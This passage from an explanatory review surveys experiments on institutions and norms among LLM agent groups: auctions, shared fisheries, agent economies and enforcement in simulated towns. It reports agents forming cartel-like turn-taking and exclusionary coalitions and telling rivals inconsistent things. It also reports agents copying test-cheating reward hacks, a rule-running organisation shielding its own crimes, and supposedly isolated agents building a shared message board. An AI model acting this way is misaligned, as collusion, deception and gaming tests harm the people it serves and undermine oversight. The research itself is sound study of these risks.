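In another version, one of the five agents started each task with 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. What this advantage was worth depended on the model:

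| Credits the richer agent had left | GLM-5.3: share of rounds won | GPT-5.6 Luna: share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| More than two thirds | 45% | 84% |
| One third to two thirds | 25% | 33% (only 3 rounds) |
| Less than one third | 11% | 53% |

GLM-5.3's richer agent spent its credits early and then fell behind. Luna's richer agent bid an average of 1,136 while it still had most of its credits, more than any rival could have paid, and it kept winning more than half its rounds even when its budget was low. Money therefore gave a lasting advantage in the population that formed no coalitions, but with only two models, the link between the two may be a coincidence.

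Some institutions worked against outsiders. In an *exclusionary coalition*, an agent ranks a favoured partner ahead of others whose requests are just as good. Kumar and colleagues found this in 6% of GLM-5.2's rounds, 3% of Kimi K3's and 2% of Opus 5's. In less than 1% of its rounds, GLM-5.2 also tried to divide its rivals by telling them inconsistent things. Even peaceful turn-taking can harm others. Cartels rig auctions by having bidders agree to alternate, and these agents made the same kind of agreement without any instruction from the people whose work was waiting.

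### Did the agents do what they wrote?

Kumar and colleagues' labels depend heavily on language, and what an agent writes may not match what it does. In one of their examples, two GLM-5.3 agents tied in round 3, and worker 2 gave way in return for worker 5's promise of support at the next tie, which came in round 4. In its private reasoning in that round, worker 5 wrote that it was honouring the promise in full and put worker 2 first. But in messages from the same round, it asked worker 2 to let it go first and told a third agent that it had ranked itself first on its own ballot. Kumar and colleagues use the round as an example of both reciprocity and loyalty, although only the final ballot could show whether worker 5 kept its promise.

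The labels may also be unreliable. One of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the eight models under study, and Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed with one another or with human readers. The labels also depend on where the boundaries between the types are drawn. "Shortest job first" counts as non-institutional, even though the Kimi K3 group had turned it into a standing rule.

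As in the naming game, the agents may also have drawn on human writing, since putting short jobs first is a textbook scheduling method. Their instructions also included hints that the same workers might negotiate many times and that the history could help them learn what persuades the others.

Training does not seem to have fixed which rule a group would adopt. When several GLM-5.3 agents made identical bids for the same times, one group ranked them by their place in line, while two agents in another group agreed to take turns. These are only two cases, but researchers could restart the same group many times to see whether the way it broke ties varied.

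Kumar and colleagues did not establish whether agents punish rule-breakers or whether the institutions improved anyone's results. The agents had institutions in the sense of persistent rules, but there is little evidence of norms backed by penalties.

### Fishing a lake to death

Earlier language models often failed at a much simpler problem. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish the same lake for up to twelve months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 11, the lake is finished in the fourth month:

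| Month | Fish at the start | Caught | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Piatti and colleagues ran this and two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4 in 7%, while many smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month. Agents that could communicate overused the resource 21% less, and most of what they wrote was negotiation.

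Newer models do better but still fail often. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a month to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups reached the end with no agent starving.

Rehm then let the agents make laws. An agent could propose a law as a short computer program, and if a majority approved, the simulation enforced it in every later round. Survival without starvation rose to 75%. The increase could be due to chance, because with 40 runs in each condition, the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

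The laws did not save groups whose lake could no longer feed everyone. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 tons, enough for four agents but not five. Agents often proposed expelling a member, which would have saved most of the group, but only 1.6% of these laws passed when the preview named the agent who would go. Rehm then put one expulsion law to repeated votes and changed only its timing. It passed 8% of the time when it removed a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would come in a later round and the preview named nobody.

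In this version, extra reasoning raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, always by reducing the number of members. It does not help everywhere. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by doing so. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that the reasoning models that free-rode in *Corrupted by Reasoning* also avoided punishing others when they would lose by it themselves. An agent that punishes a rule-breaker bears the whole loss but shares the benefit, so careful calculation can lead every agent to leave punishment to others. More capable agents may therefore be better at writing rules without being more willing to enforce them.

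### Loans, votes and families

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) compared what agents promised with what they did, counting a loan or a deal only when recorded events confirmed it. Each of their worlds contained six agents, which began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day and shut down permanently at zero. The agents could earn energy only by solving computer-security puzzles, and there were three puzzles a day. They could also send one another messages and energy, and hold elections.

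In a preliminary world without puzzles, agents talked and voted but never gave one another any energy. In twelve worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that would otherwise have lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it. This suggests that agents need something to produce before they trade, although one world without production is weak evidence.

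In six of the twelve worlds, the winner of an election decided who got each puzzle. In the other six, the winner had only a title and the system assigned puzzles at random. Four more worlds kept the winner's power but made energy symbolic, so that running out had no effect:

| | Winner assigns work (6 worlds) | Winner has only a title (6 worlds) | Winner assigns work, energy symbolic (4 worlds) |
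|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers of energy | 52 | 34 | 1 |
| Loans | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Promises of work | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Promises kept | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Votes exchanged for work | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Agents traded votes for work only where the election winner could assign work. When energy no longer mattered, they stopped rescuing one another but still competed for office. Giving winners the power to assign work increased inequality, partly because they gave more of it to themselves, but it also left fewer puzzles unassigned. These relations therefore depended on what agents could do to one another. The agents kept fewer than half of their promises of work, although only two of the rest were clear breaches.

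A pattern is less informative when the design already contains most of it. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated eighteen agents that shared out work over thirty rounds. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. The agents soon settled into fixed jobs, and only 6.9% of their work proposals passed between the two families. If the agents had sent proposals at random, the figure would have been about 24%, because 72 of the 306 possible sender-receiver pairs link the two families.

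But the researchers had given the agents kinship, emotions and a measure of closeness to one another, and had grouped them by closeness before they made any proposals. Ji and colleagues also report that authority arose without anyone granting it. They measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals, and found that it depended mainly on how many proposals the agent made. This may be weak evidence about authority, because if every proposal has the same chance of being adopted, an agent that makes twice as many will on average have twice as many adopted.

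### Who enforces the rules?

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town, Emergence World, whose agents could pass laws but also steal, fight and burn down buildings. Nothing enforced the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises the company's runs with different models. All ten agents in the Grok world died within four days. All ten also died in the GPT-5-mini world, although there was little violence, while all ten survived in the Gemini world despite a great deal of violence. The company ran only one world for each model, however, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules in their own version of the town.

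Their version used only Grok agents and compared two ways of enforcing rules. When the software refused harmful actions outright, it blocked 341 attempts across 18 runs, and no crimes occurred in any run. This shows that the software worked, but not whether the agents developed norms.

The other way was to let crimes happen and punish them afterwards, which is closer to how a norm works. In one of the studies, agents could report a crime from anywhere in the town. When there was a shared record of every action, 92% of reports were proved, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Punishment did not change the offenders' behaviour. After a penalty, the same agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour, and offenders attacked the agents that had reported them.

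One agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study, and its instructions had encouraged it to offend. The result may therefore mean only that a penalty affects an agent's behavior less than its prompt does. Two of the researchers also designed the record-keeping protocol under test, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

In a final study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town and cheated. It let 71 of its own agents' crimes through, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. The other agents kept sending it reports. They never struck back or proposed to expel any of its agents, although they could have done both. They used the institution they had been given and did not try to replace it when it failed.

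### When the shared habit is cheating

Agents can also pick up habits that break the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems that each had one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated.

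Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it far more often when it was labeled "accepted", which suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. But many also copied cheats that the system had rejected. After an AI reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. A cheat also shows agents how to pass the test, so they can copy it without believing that the group approves.

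Vaid studied networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings also worked well in small teams, but if the system had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite them.

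Luna is the model that formed no coalitions on Kumar's shared computer. A population may therefore need less ability to pick up a bad habit than to negotiate a rule. Ability might also help agents resist bad habits. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This may be due more to its training than to its ability.

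Agents have also developed conventions outside experiments on social behaviour. Kumar and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had set up a shared message board with its own conventions.

### What agents can do that people cannot

Theories of reputation and trust mostly assume that each member of a group has one body, one memory and one name, but artificial agents need not have any of these. The experiments above provide evidence about some of the consequences, but much of what follows is conjecture.

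Copying agents probably makes reputation less effective at deterring cheating. Suppose a good name is worth 100 points to its owner and one act of cheating earns 10. A single agent would lose by cheating, but an owner running twenty copies under the same name could have them all cheat at once and earn 200 before others found out. Partners could protect themselves by limiting how many deals one name may have open at a time. An owner could also use copies to control votes. If three of the five agents on a shared computer were copies run by one owner, that owner could decide every ballot.

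Copying might also help agents trust each other, because an agent that has dealt with one copy already knows something about the others. But in Vaid's results, the same model cheated 7% of the time in one situation and 94% in another, so a copy's good record is useful evidence only about behavior in similar situations.

**Resetting** an agent's memory undermines relationships, as the GLM-5.3 agents without memory showed, but it can also remove bad habits. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and 32% among agents that had started without seeing a cheat. A reset would presumably erase a habit of keeping promises just as easily. It would also make doing favours risky, because the agent that received one might have no record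 of it. A shared written record would help, as long as the reset agent consulted it and agreed to return the favours its predecessor had received.

Agents can easily take **new identities**. If anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name, a group has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) for people who use the internet under invented names.

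Press and Dyson's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma illustrate how distrusting newcomers deters cheats but also harms honest agents. Each agent earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5. If a group trusts strangers, an agent can defect, change its name and earn 5 in every round. If the group instead defects against each newcomer for its first two rounds, the cheat earns 1, 1 and 5 before it has to start again. That averages 2.33 per round, so it would do better to keep its name and earn 3 by cooperating. But every honest newcomer also loses 4 points, which is about 1% of what it could have earned over a hundred rounds, or a third of what it could have earned over four.

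Piatti and colleagues' fishery shows why a group might be wary of newcomers. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four established agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. Identities that are easy to create therefore undermine reputation and favour closed groups whose members already know one another. Requiring a deposit, or proof of who owns an agent, would make new identities harder to create.

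Speed probably favours trust between agents that meet repeatedly. An agent with one hour left to run could lose six future dealings by cheating a partner it deals with every ten minutes, but 3,600 if they deal every second. At that faster rate, two rounds of distrust would delay an honest newcomer by only a couple of seconds. But speed also helps bad habits spread, and a group could adopt one before a person checked the log.

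**Correlated choices** can replace trust. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to act alike, so each can choose as if it were choosing for all. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), five identical agents in the fishery used a set procedure for reasoning about roles and shared resources. Each took 10 tons in the first month, exactly the sustainable share, although none had proposed it. *Kant-Q* (2026) builds the idea into a learning program that picks a single action for all agents, and each agent caught the maximum of 120 tons over the year. Agents that learned separately to maximise the total catch also preserved the lake, but their catches averaged 113 tons and were unequal.

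Groups of copies need no reputations, but they are vulnerable to shared mistakes. If one copy wrongly concludes that 11 tons is a safe catch, the others probably will too, and the lake's fish stock will collapse in the fourth month.

Acting alike also doesn't help when agents need to do different things. On the shared computer, all five agents in one GLM-5.3 group opened by asking for first place for 120 seconds, and three of them bid the same amount. The price rule could not separate those three, so they had to find another way to choose. Some of the institutions Kumar and colleagues observed may therefore have arisen because the agents were so similar. Researchers could test this by putting five different models on the shared computer. If their bids seldom matched, they would need fewer tie-breaks and might make fewer rules, even if all of them were capable of making rules.
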